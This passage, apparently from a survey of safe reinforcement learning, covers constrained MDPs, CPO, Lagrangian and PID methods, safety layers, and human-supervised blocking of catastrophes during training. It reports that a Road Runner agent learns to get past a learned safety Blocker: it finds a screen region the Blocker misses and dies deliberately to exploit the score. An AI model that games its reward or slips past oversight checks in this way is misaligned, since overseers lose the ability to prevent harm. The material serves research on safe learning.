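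The effect of a limit on expected cost depends on whether the average is over actions in each state or over everything the agent might be doing at that moment. Wachi and colleagues list a constraint of the second kind, which limits expected cost at each time step. An agent that is unsafe throughout 2% of its episodes has an expected cost of 0.02 at every step, so it meets a limit of 0.025. Only a stricter version, which requires every actual step to stay within the limit, reliably excludes this agent.

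Researchers can turn a limit on each episode's total cost into a limit on every step by tracking the remaining budget. The agent starts with the full budget, subtracts each cost, and must never incur a cost larger than the remainder. With discounting, it also divides the remainder by γ after each step. Wachi and colleagues show that staying within the remainder at each step is equivalent to keeping the total within the budget. An agent that tracks its remaining budget can take the short route early in a long job and take fewer risks later.

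A zero budget is the strictest option. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if the probability of incurring any cost is zero. Szepesvári notes that a designer can forbid states this way by assigning −1 to each one and setting the threshold at zero. He also sets the discount factor to zero, which looks like a slip because the constraint would then cover only the first step.

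A zero budget makes sense for an event that must never happen. But there may be no policy that meets it, just as there may be none that guarantees the agent can return to its starting point. An agent that learns of dangers only by running into them also can't meet a zero budget during training.

Wachi and colleagues observe that constraints requiring safety in every case usually give more safety and less reward than constraints on averages. Among the representative works on agents that learn while acting in their survey, the most popular constraint is a budget on expected cumulative cost, but it has the fewest guarantees of safety during training. Wachi and colleagues credit only one of the 17 works that use it with such a guarantee, compared with seven of the eight that require every step to stay under a fixed limit. Some of those seven guarantees need strong assumptions, such as SafeMDP's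 safe starting set and smooth terrain.

Cost budgets are popular because expected cumulative cost has the same mathematical form as expected return. Researchers can therefore combine the two into one signal and reuse algorithms built for ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Does a constraint add anything to a reward?

Rich Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. If he is right, constraints are at most a convenience. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020) took roughly this view, stating that designers can typically build constraints into the reward but that specifying them directly is often much easier.

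Szepesvári argued that a single reward on the same states and actions cannot always replace a constrained problem. With a single reward, some optimal policy never randomises, but in some CMDPs every policy that never randomises is worse than the best one. For the delivery robot, a reward that makes the 4/7 mixture optimal must score both routes equally, so always taking the short route is also optimal.

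*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows a similar result for a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs. A reward that depends only on the state and action, and never changes over time, can't express the goals of these problems. But the paper also recasts the problems as a two-player game, much like the game with the Lagrange multiplier, in which reward is enough if it can change over time.

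Szepesvári thought the reward hypothesis was too limiting for problems with constraints. But methods for a single reward still work inside a procedure that keeps readjusting the Lagrange multiplier, and he took this as a reason for researchers to understand the simpler single-reward problem thoroughly first.

The mathematical argument may matter less for safety than it seems. It relies on problems in which the best policy is a mixture, and the robot's mixture is best only because low-cost trips can offset high-cost ones. If a cost of 40 is unacceptable on any single trip, the robot should always take the long route, and any fixed penalty between 0.114 and 1.2 achieves that. But the designer doesn't know those two numbers before training, so Ray and colleagues' practical argument holds even where a single reward would be enough.

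## How do learning algorithms stay within the budget?

With a cost budget, the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty, but the learning algorithm has to find it while the agent is already acting. Most constrained algorithms eventually end up near the budget, though they differ in how far they exceed it before then.

### Adjusting the multiplier

The simplest approach is the Lagrangian or primal-dual method, which changes the Lagrange multiplier λ as the agent learns:

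1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Average the cost per episode to estimate the policy's expected cost, J_C.
3. Replace λ with λ + α(J_C − d), or with 0 if that is negative. The multiplier rises when cost is over the budget d and falls when it is under. The learning rate α sets how fast.
4. Change the policy to increase return minus λ times cost, then start again.

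Suppose the delivery robot from the previous section starts with λ = 0 and α = 0.001, and after each batch of trips it switches to whichever route scores better. The short route has a cost of 40, which is 15 over the budget, so each batch on it adds 0.015 to λ. The long route scores better only once λ passes 0.114, so the first eight batches are over budget. Each batch on the long route then subtracts 0.02 from λ, and the robot settles into a repeating pattern of four batches on the short route and three on the long one. The average cost over the pattern is exactly 25, but neither route has an expected cost of 25, and four of every seven batches are well over budget.

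A neural network changes gradually, which adds a delay. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the resulting overshoot in terms of control engineering. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it keeps rising while cost is over budget and peaks just as cost returns to the limit. By then the penalty is too high, and it pushes cost well below the limit. The multiplier slowly falls again, the agent returns to pursuing reward, and cost climbs past the limit before the penalty has risen enough to stop it. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, cost and multiplier oscillated like this throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

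Proofs that the method converges to a feasible policy require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may then violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. In their experiments, a faster multiplier removed the oscillations, but the multiplier itself swung between extremes and the agent earned less reward.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

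Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy within budget throughout training. Measuring a new policy's cost directly requires running it, and by then any harm is done. CPO therefore estimates the cost from episodes the agent has already completed with its current policy.

The estimate uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is how much more future cost the agent should expect if it takes action a in state s and then goes back to its current policy. The estimated cost of a new policy π is

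J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ),

where π_k is the current policy, the states come from π_k and the actions from π. If γ is 0.99 and the new policy's actions have an average cost advantage of 0.01, the estimate goes up by 1. CPO uses the same kind of estimate, or surrogate, for reward.

The surrogate doesn't account for a different policy also visiting different states, so it is accurate only when the two policies are similar. CPO therefore searches within a trust region, the set of policies whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current one is at most δ. This divergence measures how much the policies' action probabilities differ.

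Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and collect a batch of experience, 50,000 or 100,000 steps in the experiments.
2. Estimate the gradients g and b, which give the change in reward and in cost for a small change in each of the network's parameters. Also estimate c, the amount by which the current cost exceeds the budget.
3. Find the parameter change x that maximises gᵀx, subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ. The matrix H turns a change in parameters into an approximate divergence between policies.
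4. If no change meets both conditions, ignore reward and take the step within the trust region that reduces cost most.
5. Shrink the step if necessary until the surrogate constraint holds on the collected data.

A network with a single parameter shows the difference between an ordinary update and a recovery step. With g = 1, b = 2, H = 1 and δ = 0.01, the trust region allows steps of up to 0.141 in either direction. If the policy is 0.1 under budget, the cost condition limits the step to 0.05, and CPO takes that step. If the policy is 0.5 over budget, it needs a step of −0.25 to get back within budget, which the trust region doesn't allow. CPO then takes a recovery step of −0.141, which leaves the policy about 0.22 over budget, and continues from there in the next update.

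The calculation in the third step also produces a multiplier. Because CPO computes a new multiplier for each update, it avoids the running total that makes the Lagrangian method overshoot.

### How strong is the guarantee?

Achiam and colleagues first derived a more cautious update, which penalizes every departure from the current policy. They proved that it never lowers the return or breaks the constraint, as long as the first policy is feasible. Someone therefore has to supply a safe starting policy, unless the untrained one happens to be safe. When γ is close to 1, the penalties are so steep that the agent may hardly learn, so CPO replaces them with a trust region.

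The trust region weakens the guarantee. Even if the agent solves the surrogate problem exactly, the proof says only that

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε_C/(1 − γ)²,

where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, the permitted excess is about 140. But if an unsafe step costs 1 and a safe step 0, the total discounted cost can never be more than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An agent that was unsafe at every single step would satisfy the bound. With the discount of 0.995 that Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments, the permitted excess is about 563 and the maximum possible cost is 200.

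The excess allowed by the bound shrinks only with the square root of the step size δ. To bring the excess in the first example down to 1 with ε_C still at 0.1, δ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller. The practical algorithm also uses samples and approximations, which the bound doesn't cover. So I'd put little weight on the theorem as a safety guarantee at these settings, and the case for CPO rests on how it performed.

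Because the approximations can allow violations, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin called cost shaping. A small neural network learns to predict the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, 20 for the more complex robots in the Circle task. CPO adds this probability to the cost. A robot heading for a forbidden area therefore incurs some cost before it arrives, which makes the constraint stricter than the one the designer wrote. But the predictor learns from the agent's own experience, so it has the weakness that García and Fernández saw in earlier measures of risk.

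### Circles, apples and bombs

The 2017 experiments used two tasks. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running fast around a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a strip narrower than the circle. There are no walls, so only the cost discourages it from leaving the strip. In Gather, it earns a reward of 10 for each green apple and incurs a cost of 1 for each red bomb. Achiam and colleagues trained a simple point mass and a four-legged "ant" on both tasks, and a humanoid on Circle only.

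Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a primal-dual method that used the same trust-region updates. In every task, CPO brought cost almost directly to the limit and kept it close. The primal-dual method usually ended within budget but often over- or under-corrected on the way. In Ant-Circle, it roughly met the constraint until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run. Cost then spiked because the multiplier, adequate for a slow ant, was too low for a fast one. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass within budget but could substantially reduce its return. They argued that a high starting value wouldn't be enough in general, because the multiplier would come down and the agent could still learn a new, dangerous behavior afterwards.

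Fixed penalties did worse. In Ant-Circle, agents trained with a penalty of 1 per unit of cost incurred very high costs, while agents trained with a penalty of 5 never learned to earn any reward. Any usable penalty would have been between 1 and 5.

These results are good evidence that CPO controls average cost better than a slowly adjusting multiplier. They are weaker evidence about individual accidents, because the curves average over many episodes and over five or ten training runs. Most of the curves also plot the shaped cost, which CPO was constraining. In a separate comparison on the true cost, CPO nearly met the constraint without shaping, and shaping corrected almost all of the remaining error.

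Later researchers tried to simplify the update, partly because CPO did no better than plain Lagrangian methods in OpenAI's 2019 Safety Gym experiments. In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) split it into a step that ignores cost, followed by a move to the nearest policy that satisfies the surrogate constraint. They reported 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods, averaged over four tasks. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, replied that these results don't consistently beat CPO's. Their own algorithm, FOCOPS, computes the ideal next policy regardless of whether the network can represent it, then trains the network to resemble it. This avoids CPO's matrix calculations, which they blamed for some of its errors. Both algorithms have the same worst-case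 formula as CPO, so the excess of 140 applies to them too.

### Correcting each action

CPO constrains a policy's average cost. Dalal and colleagues considered this unsuitable for equipment that must stay within its limits in every state, so they left the learning algorithm unchanged and added a safety layer between the policy and the machine.

The layer relies on a measurable safety signal, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall. A neural network learns how sensitive the signal is to each part of the action, and the layer predicts

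next signal ≈ current signal + g(s)ᵀa,

where g(s) is the list of sensitivities in state s. If the prediction is within the limit, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise the layer makes the smallest change to the action that brings the prediction back to the limit. Suppose a ball at position 0.85 must stay below 0.9, and each unit of velocity moves it by 0.1. If the policy proposes a velocity of 1, the ball would reach 0.95, so the layer cuts the velocity to 0.5. Because the model is linear in the action, the correction takes a few lines of arithmetic, provided that only one limit matters at a time.

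Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on two tasks with a ball and two with a spaceship, all in simulation. With the layer, the agent never broke a constraint in any of the ten runs on each task. Penalising the agent for getting close to a boundary failed on all four tasks, even with the best of six margins. The layer also sped up learning, because crossing a boundary ended the episode. In the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target.

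The published counts of zero come from test episodes and exclude an earlier phase in which the agent acted at random for 1,000 episodes per task to supply data for the safety model. Those episodes ended whenever the agent crossed a limit, so some of the harm may have moved to this earlier phase. A company with years of operating logs could avoid the phase by using those as data. Dalal and colleagues also set the limits slightly inside the real boundaries to leave room for momentum.

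A harder problem is that the layer looks only one step ahead. Dalal and colleagues acknowledged that this suits systems in which one or a few actions can correct a problem. In Hans and colleagues' turbine, a layer that checked only the next reading would have changed the action too late.

### An allowance for every state

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to look further ahead while still checking one state at a time. They borrowed the Lyapunov function from control theory, where engineers use it to prove that a system is stable. Here it works like an allowance. The function L gives each state a maximum for the cost still to come, and it has to start within the budget, so L(x₀) ≤ d. In every state x, the policy must then satisfy

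expected cost now + expected L at the next state ≤ L(x).

A policy that obeys this rule everywhere can't exceed the budget on average, because no step uses more of the allowance than is available. The rule is also linear in the action probabilities, which makes it easy to enforce.

The method builds L from a baseline policy that is already feasible. Suppose the baseline has a cost of 5 per episode, the budget is 25 and an episode lasts 100 steps on average. The algorithm can spread the unused 20 over the episode as an extra 0.2 per step, then look for the policy with the best return that stays within the enlarged allowance. That policy becomes the new baseline, and the calculation repeats. Chow and colleagues proved that if one policy in this sequence is feasible, so is the next.

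The experiments used a 25 by 25 grid in which an agent had to reach a goal while limiting how often it passed through obstacles. When the algorithm was given the probabilities, the version that repeatedly improves a policy satisfied the constraint at every density of obstacles, while Lagrangian methods started to break it as obstacles became more common. In the learning experiments, the agents started from random policies, so safety was not guaranteed at first, but once an agent had found a safe policy, all its later ones remained safe. Neural networks estimated the allowances in these experiments, and the proof applies only if their errors are small.

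Chow and colleagues extended the approach to robots with continuous movements in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019). But Stooke and colleagues thought the approach's gains over Lagrangian methods were mixed and that it was hard to implement and tune.

### A more responsive multiplier

Stooke and colleagues went back to the simple loop and changed only the rule for the multiplier. Their version is a PID controller, the standard device for holding a temperature or a speed at a set value. It adds three terms, each with its own adjustable weight:

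- The integral term is the running total of past violations, as in the ordinary method.
- The proportional term depends on how far cost is over budget now, so it reacts at once and fades as soon as cost comes down.
- The derivative term depends on how fast cost is rising. If cost jumps from 15 to 23 under a budget of 25, the ordinary rule still lowers the multiplier, while this term pushes it up.

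In Safety Gym, adding the proportional term damped most of the oscillations. It reduced total violations over training on all four tasks studied in detail, across a wide range of learning rates, and the agents kept a high return. In the example shown, the derivative term could prevent overshoot altogether. Neither term adds a new guarantee, because a controller can only respond to costs that the agent has already incurred.

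*Saute RL* (2022) found less benefit. Its proposed method, Sauté, adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes, and the comparison included these costs per episode during training on a Safety Gym task with a simulated car:

| Method | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
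| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The PID controller had a lower mean cost than the ordinary Lagrangian method but a worse 99th percentile, and *Saute RL* reported no significant difference between them even after a lot of tuning. *Saute RL* proposes a rival method, so its comparison calls for some caution. Sauté also had bad episodes. If at least 99% of its episodes had zero cost and the mean was 0.22, the rest must have had an average cost of at least 22.

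### What can be guaranteed during training?

Recent proofs give much stronger guarantees than CPO's bound but assume more. Some limit the total harm during learning without ruling it out. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) covers problems with a particular linear structure and counts only the episodes that go over budget, so that safe ones can't cancel them out. With high probability, the total violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes would allow about ten times as much violation. The average violation per episode shrinks towards zero, but any given episode may still be unsafe.

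In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent's policies may be unsafe during an initial estimation phase. After that, with high probability, every policy meets the constraints. This guarantee is little help if a violation during the estimation phase can't be undone.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) aim for zero cost with *SB-TRPO*, a model-free method related to CPO. Each update must achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region, and can use the rest of the step to increase reward. They prove that an idealised version converges to zero cost when the number of states is finite. For the practical version, they guarantee only local improvements, under conditions on the gradients. Neither result guarantees that the agent is safe before it converges.

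Experiments with other learned constraints show the same early violations. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to rule out unsafe actions. Its violation rate fell close to zero and stayed below that of a Lagrangian method, but was higher at the start, when the model was untrained. In *MC-CPO* (2026), a simulated tutoring agent with an adjustable multiplier kept violations near zero only "after initial transients".

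Guarantees that hold throughout learning mostly come from methods that model the environment and track the model's uncertainty. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw a finite set of models that might describe how a robot moves and require a plan to be safe in all of them. They proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the agent stays safe throughout learning with high probability, and they tested the method in simulation and on real robots. *ActSafe* (2024) has a similar guarantee for systems that belong to a particular class of functions. Its designers also scaled it up to Safety Gym's camera-based tasks, where they reported significantly fewer violations rather than none. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) uses a Gaussian process, as SafeMDP did, and its proof requires the controller to take measurements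 often enough.

An engineer can sometimes check that a particular machine meets the conditions for a guarantee, which makes it useful. But an agent that starts with a random policy and no prior knowledge has no such guarantee early in training, as Dalal and colleagues pointed out in 2018.

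## Can a human block every catastrophe while an agent learns?

An untrained agent can't tell which actions are dangerous, but a person watching it often can. If the person stops each dangerous action before it takes effect, the agent can learn without doing harm, and nobody has to write a cost function first. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this on three Atari games. Nobody can watch an agent for 100 million steps, so their scheme, Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), needs a person only at the start. A classifier called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's decisions and then takes over. It stopped every catastrophe in two of the games, but in Road Runner the agent found a way to die that the Blocker didn't recognise.

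### A program between the agent and the world

HIRL grew out of *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which places a program between the agent and its environment. The program can change the states and rewards the agent receives and the actions that reach the environment. Because it treats the agent as a black box, the same safeguard works with any learning algorithm. The drawback is that the agent can't ask the human informative questions, and the human doesn't know what the agent has already learned.

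One example is a grid with lava pits. When the agent tries to step into lava, the program blocks the move, leaves the agent in the same square and gives it a reward of −200 or less. It also stores the square and the move in a table so that it can block the same move automatically in future. Once the agent has tried every catastrophic move, the human can stop watching.

Blocking can work even when the human's knowledge is imperfect. Suppose someone can estimate the long-term value of every action to within β, and the program blocks any action that looks more than 2β worse than the best-looking one. It will never block the best action, because errors of up to β in each of two estimates can make that action look at most 2β worse than another. Any action it allows is at most 4β worse than the best. With β = 5, the program blocks actions that look more than 10 worse, and the actions it allows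 are at most 20 worse than the best. Abel and colleagues state this bound for the agent's overall performance, but their proof covers only a single action, and the losses from repeated mistakes can add up.

One experiment tested blocking on Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, with a large penalty added for moving the paddle too fast. Over 400,000 actions, an unblocked agent learned to respect the speed limit and ended up nearly as good as a blocked one, but its total return over the whole of training was about five times worse. A short program did the blocking, since checking a speed takes one comparison. The experiment therefore didn't show whether a person could do the job.

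An Atari game has far too many possible screens to list in a table, so Abel and colleagues proposed training a classifier on the human's decisions. They expected three problems. The human might have to watch for a very long time to collect enough examples. A fast car can't brake at the last second, so the human would have to spot some dangers well in advance. The classifier would also have to recognise every catastrophe, even though the agent keeps getting into new situations as it learns.

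### How HIRL works

Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the overseer considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car may drive slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian. This rule amounts to a constraint with a budget of zero, where the overseer's decisions replace a written cost function.

The experiments went as follows:

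1. An untrained agent starts playing a slowed-down version of the game, and a person watches every frame for about 4.5 hours. Saunders and Sastry did this themselves.
2. Whenever the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person sends a safe action to the game instead and replaces the agent's reward with a penalty. The computer records each screen, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
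3. The researchers pause the game and train the Blocker, a neural network, to predict the person's decisions. It gives each proposed action a score and blocks any action whose score exceeds a threshold.
4. They choose the threshold so that the Blocker misses as few catastrophes as possible. It can start very low, which blocks many harmless actions too, and rise until the agent is able to learn the game.
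5. The Blocker takes over from the person, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker never retires, however well the agent behaves.

The Blocker also needs a safe action to replace each one it blocks. Saunders and colleagues wrote simple rules to choose the replacement instead of training the network to copy the person's substitutes. They also had to decide what to count as a catastrophe, because an Atari agent can die millions of times without any real harm.

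| Game | Stipulated catastrophe | Response to a blocked action | Catastrophes under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | Move the paddle up | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Make the same move without firing | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Make the agent choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

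In Road Runner, the rule always allowed the agent to take the action with the lowest danger score, even if every action was dangerous.

All three catastrophes are "locally avoidable", meaning that a change of course just beforehand is enough to prevent them. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past, and an overseer would need to be good at Pong to block it. Saunders and colleagues chose locally avoidable catastrophes, so the overseer only had to see that something bad was about to happen. This choice also excluded dangers like the one in Hans and colleagues' turbine, where failure is certain several steps before it becomes visible.

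Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, and in Road Runner they died at a rate of 0.005 per frame. The Blocker reduced that rate fiftyfold. Blocking didn't seem to make the games harder to learn. HIRL agents improved faster and reached much higher scores than agents that were penalized but not blocked.

The Pong Blocker also worked on agents other than the one it had learned from. Saunders and colleagues tested it on agents with different network designs and a different learning algorithm, and on an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every attempt to enter the zone, and all of the agents still mastered the game. The test was demanding, but the concept was very easy, since a paddle near the bottom of the screen looks much the same however it got there.

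### Why a penalty wasn't enough

The agents that received only penalties started out like HIRL agents, with a person blocking their catastrophes. After that, nobody blocked them, but they lost reward for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode, so no catastrophe could bring a net gain. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, which ruled out such a large penalty. The catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games, even though an agent facing the larger penalty ought to stop causing catastrophes after the first few.

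Saunders and colleagues investigated the reason in Pong. They measured how often a HIRL agent attempted catastrophes late in training, because its blocked attempts show what it would have done without a Blocker. They varied whether the policy was stochastic, picking actions at random according to its probabilities, or deterministic, always taking the action it rates highest. They also varied the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. Setting it to zero freezes the agent.

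| Policy | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Deterministic | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Stochastic | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Deterministic | 0 | 0 (0) |

While it was still learning, the deterministic agent made more attempts than the one that chose randomly, which suggests that random choices weren't the main cause. Freezing the agent cut the rate to a quarter of its earlier level with random choices and to zero without them. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. The zero in the last row therefore doesn't prove that freezing makes an agent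 safe, since someone could freeze it when that probability is high.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) explain in the shorter conference version of their paper that the agent forgets because it succeeds. Once it has learned to avoid catastrophic actions, its new experience contains no examples of them, so the network is no longer trained to treat them as bad, and the agent eventually tries one again. The Blocker doesn't forget because its training is over.

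Lagrangian methods also rely on a penalty, so they may suffer from the same forgetting.

### Dying on purpose in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player is a bird that collects seed while a coyote chases it. The bird loses a life if it touches the coyote, but on Level 1 it can easily run away. Reinforcement learning agents still learn to die there deliberately. If the bird dies at a precise moment, the game repeats part of Level 1. The agent earns more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Researchers already knew about this "Score Exploit", and a Blocker that prevented all deaths on Level 1 would have eliminated it.

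The first Blocker that Saunders and colleagues describe in detail kept deaths very low early in training, apart from a few spikes. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent had found a new version of the exploit, in which it moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The top of the screen looks different from the rest, which is presumably why the Blocker failed there. The agent had got past an even earlier Blocker in other ways.

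The agent didn't have to know anything about the Blocker to do this. It receives a penalty when the Blocker stops a death but keeps the extra points when the Blocker misses one. Reinforcement learning then makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did, so a single miss can lead to a habit. Saunders and colleagues describe the process as a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The earlier spikes in deaths came with lower scores, so they were probably ordinary misses.

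Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then trained it again. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to the 0.0001 in the table of games, so mislabelled examples seem to have caused most of the failure. But the lower rate still means about 100 deaths in every million frames. The researchers also discovered the mistakes only because the agent had died so many times, so the correction would have come too late in a setting where one death is unacceptable.

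A test on held-out data wouldn't have caught this either, because all of the Blocker's training data showed an agent at an early stage of learning. The agent played 800 frames for every frame in that data before it found the exploit. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the human could return to oversee the agent again as its behaviour changes, but this would prevent the first death of a new kind only if someone knew when to return.

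### How long would someone have to watch?

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human's time with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N.

Here t is the time a person needs to label one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes needed in the Blocker's training data. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so their product was about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

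The total was this low because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had learned this in a similar game before the human started watching, collecting the same 120 examples would take 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break or 333 eight-hour working days. Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, which Saunders and colleagues regard as the limit for a human, it would take two weeks of non-stop labelling.

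The safer the agent already is, the longer a person must watch it to train a Blocker, because it provides fewer examples of what to block. An agent that learns faster soon stops providing them, which can increase the human's work.

A version of this problem arose in Space Invaders. The agent starts on the left of the screen, and when the overseer blocked it from shooting the leftmost of three barriers, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties, and rarely went near the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples of all three barriers would take 70 hours of labelling. They instead started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right, which worked because they already knew where the dangers were.

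Some dangers also appear only late in a task. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents at the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge they could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching all those frames would take a year or more. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years.

HIRL still takes far less human time than watching the agent throughout training. The 2018 version reports that labelling 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, while the agent needed 5 million frames to reach its final level of performance. It puts the time to label all 5 million at 125 hours, but at the stated rate it would take 500.

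The formula doesn't give the size of N, which may have to be very large if the target is zero catastrophes. If a Blocker catches all of 120 new test catastrophes, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames, or 160 times in 16 million. A Blocker with a 2.5% miss rate would let four of those through. I therefore think the perfect record in Pong came more from the simplicity of the catastrophe than from the amount of data.

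### Cutting the human's time

Saunders and colleagues suggested several ways to reduce the labour. An agent could seek out catastrophes early, while the overseer is there to block them, which lowers ρ. The overseer could explain what makes an action catastrophic, so that the Blocker needs fewer examples. The overseer could also take breaks while the agent is far from danger or in places it already knows, but the program that decides when to call the overseer back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

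In *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019), the agent decides when to ask its human "parent" for guidance. Before each step, it asks with probability pᶠ, where f is the number of times it has already asked in similar surroundings, so it always asks the first time. If p is 0.5, the probability then falls to one half and one quarter. If p is 0.99, it is still about 90% after ten questions. When the agent asks, it proposes two actions, and the parent picks one or rejects both. The agent then trains its policy to predict the parent's choices, so it doesn't need to try dangerous actions to learn their rewards.

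Frye and Feige tried this on a small grid where the agent could fall into water, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent drowned about 2,300 times before it learned the best policy. With p = 0.5, the agent drowned 15 times on average and asked for guidance 25 times. With p = 0.99, it drowned 0.6 times and asked 49 times. A version that never asked before acting, and only received feedback on its past behaviour, drowned 47 times.

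Answering forty-nine questions takes far less work than watching every frame. But the parent was a program that never made mistakes, and on a small grid the agent can easily count how often it has asked in the same surroundings. Frye and Feige acknowledged that the method still had to be tested with real people in more complicated environments.

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) had a planner with a learned model of the environment control the agent at first, while a human blocked dangerous moves for up to 1,000 steps. The planner's behaviour gave the Blocker better training examples. In a grid world where an agent must stay out of the water, a Blocker trained on 500 of these steps caught every dangerous action in a test set. One trained on 500 steps from a model-free agent caught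 98%, but raised so many false alarms that only 57% of its decisions were right.

Blockers that did well in tests didn't always prevent catastrophes during training. After 1,000 steps, both kinds of Blocker caught at least 96% of dangerous actions in the test set, but adding a Blocker to the model-free agent in the same world reduced its catastrophes only from 188 to 157. The most likely explanation is that the agent later encountered situations that the test set didn't represent. The planner without a Blocker had 100 catastrophes, and the full method, which combined the two, had 22.

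A learned model can also help with catastrophes that nobody can avoid at the last moment. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) let the agent simulate several steps ahead before it acts. The Blocker scores each simulated state, and if any looks too dangerous, a planner chooses a different action. In one of their five simulated tasks, a puck accelerated too slowly to dodge a barrier at the last moment. They reported fewer catastrophes than with HIRL and the other methods they compared. However, the forecasts depend on a model that is poor at the start of training, and in these experiments Xu and colleagues chose not to train it while the human was supervising.

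In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that a Blocker would ideally be ready before the agent starts training, so that nobody has to watch and intervene in time. He said that intervening in time can be difficult even for safety drivers in self-driving cars. He still thought HIRL illustrated the useful principle that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best one.

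### Interventions on real robots

Researchers who train physical robots often have a person take over when the robot gets into trouble. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) calls the need for constant vigilance a "human bottleneck", because tiredness, slow reactions and cost limit how long training can last. Several systems from 2026 therefore automate parts of this supervision.

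In *AutoIntervene* (2026), software decides when an operator should take over from a robot and when to hand control back. Operators who decide for themselves tend to keep control for too long, so the robot trains on situations it could already handle. Across seven tasks, automatic switching had a higher average success rate than manual switching. It also needed about 74% less additional recording time than recording extra full demonstrations. The operator still makes the corrections. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second agent that learns alongside the robot makes them instead, and a human can still take over as a safety backstop.

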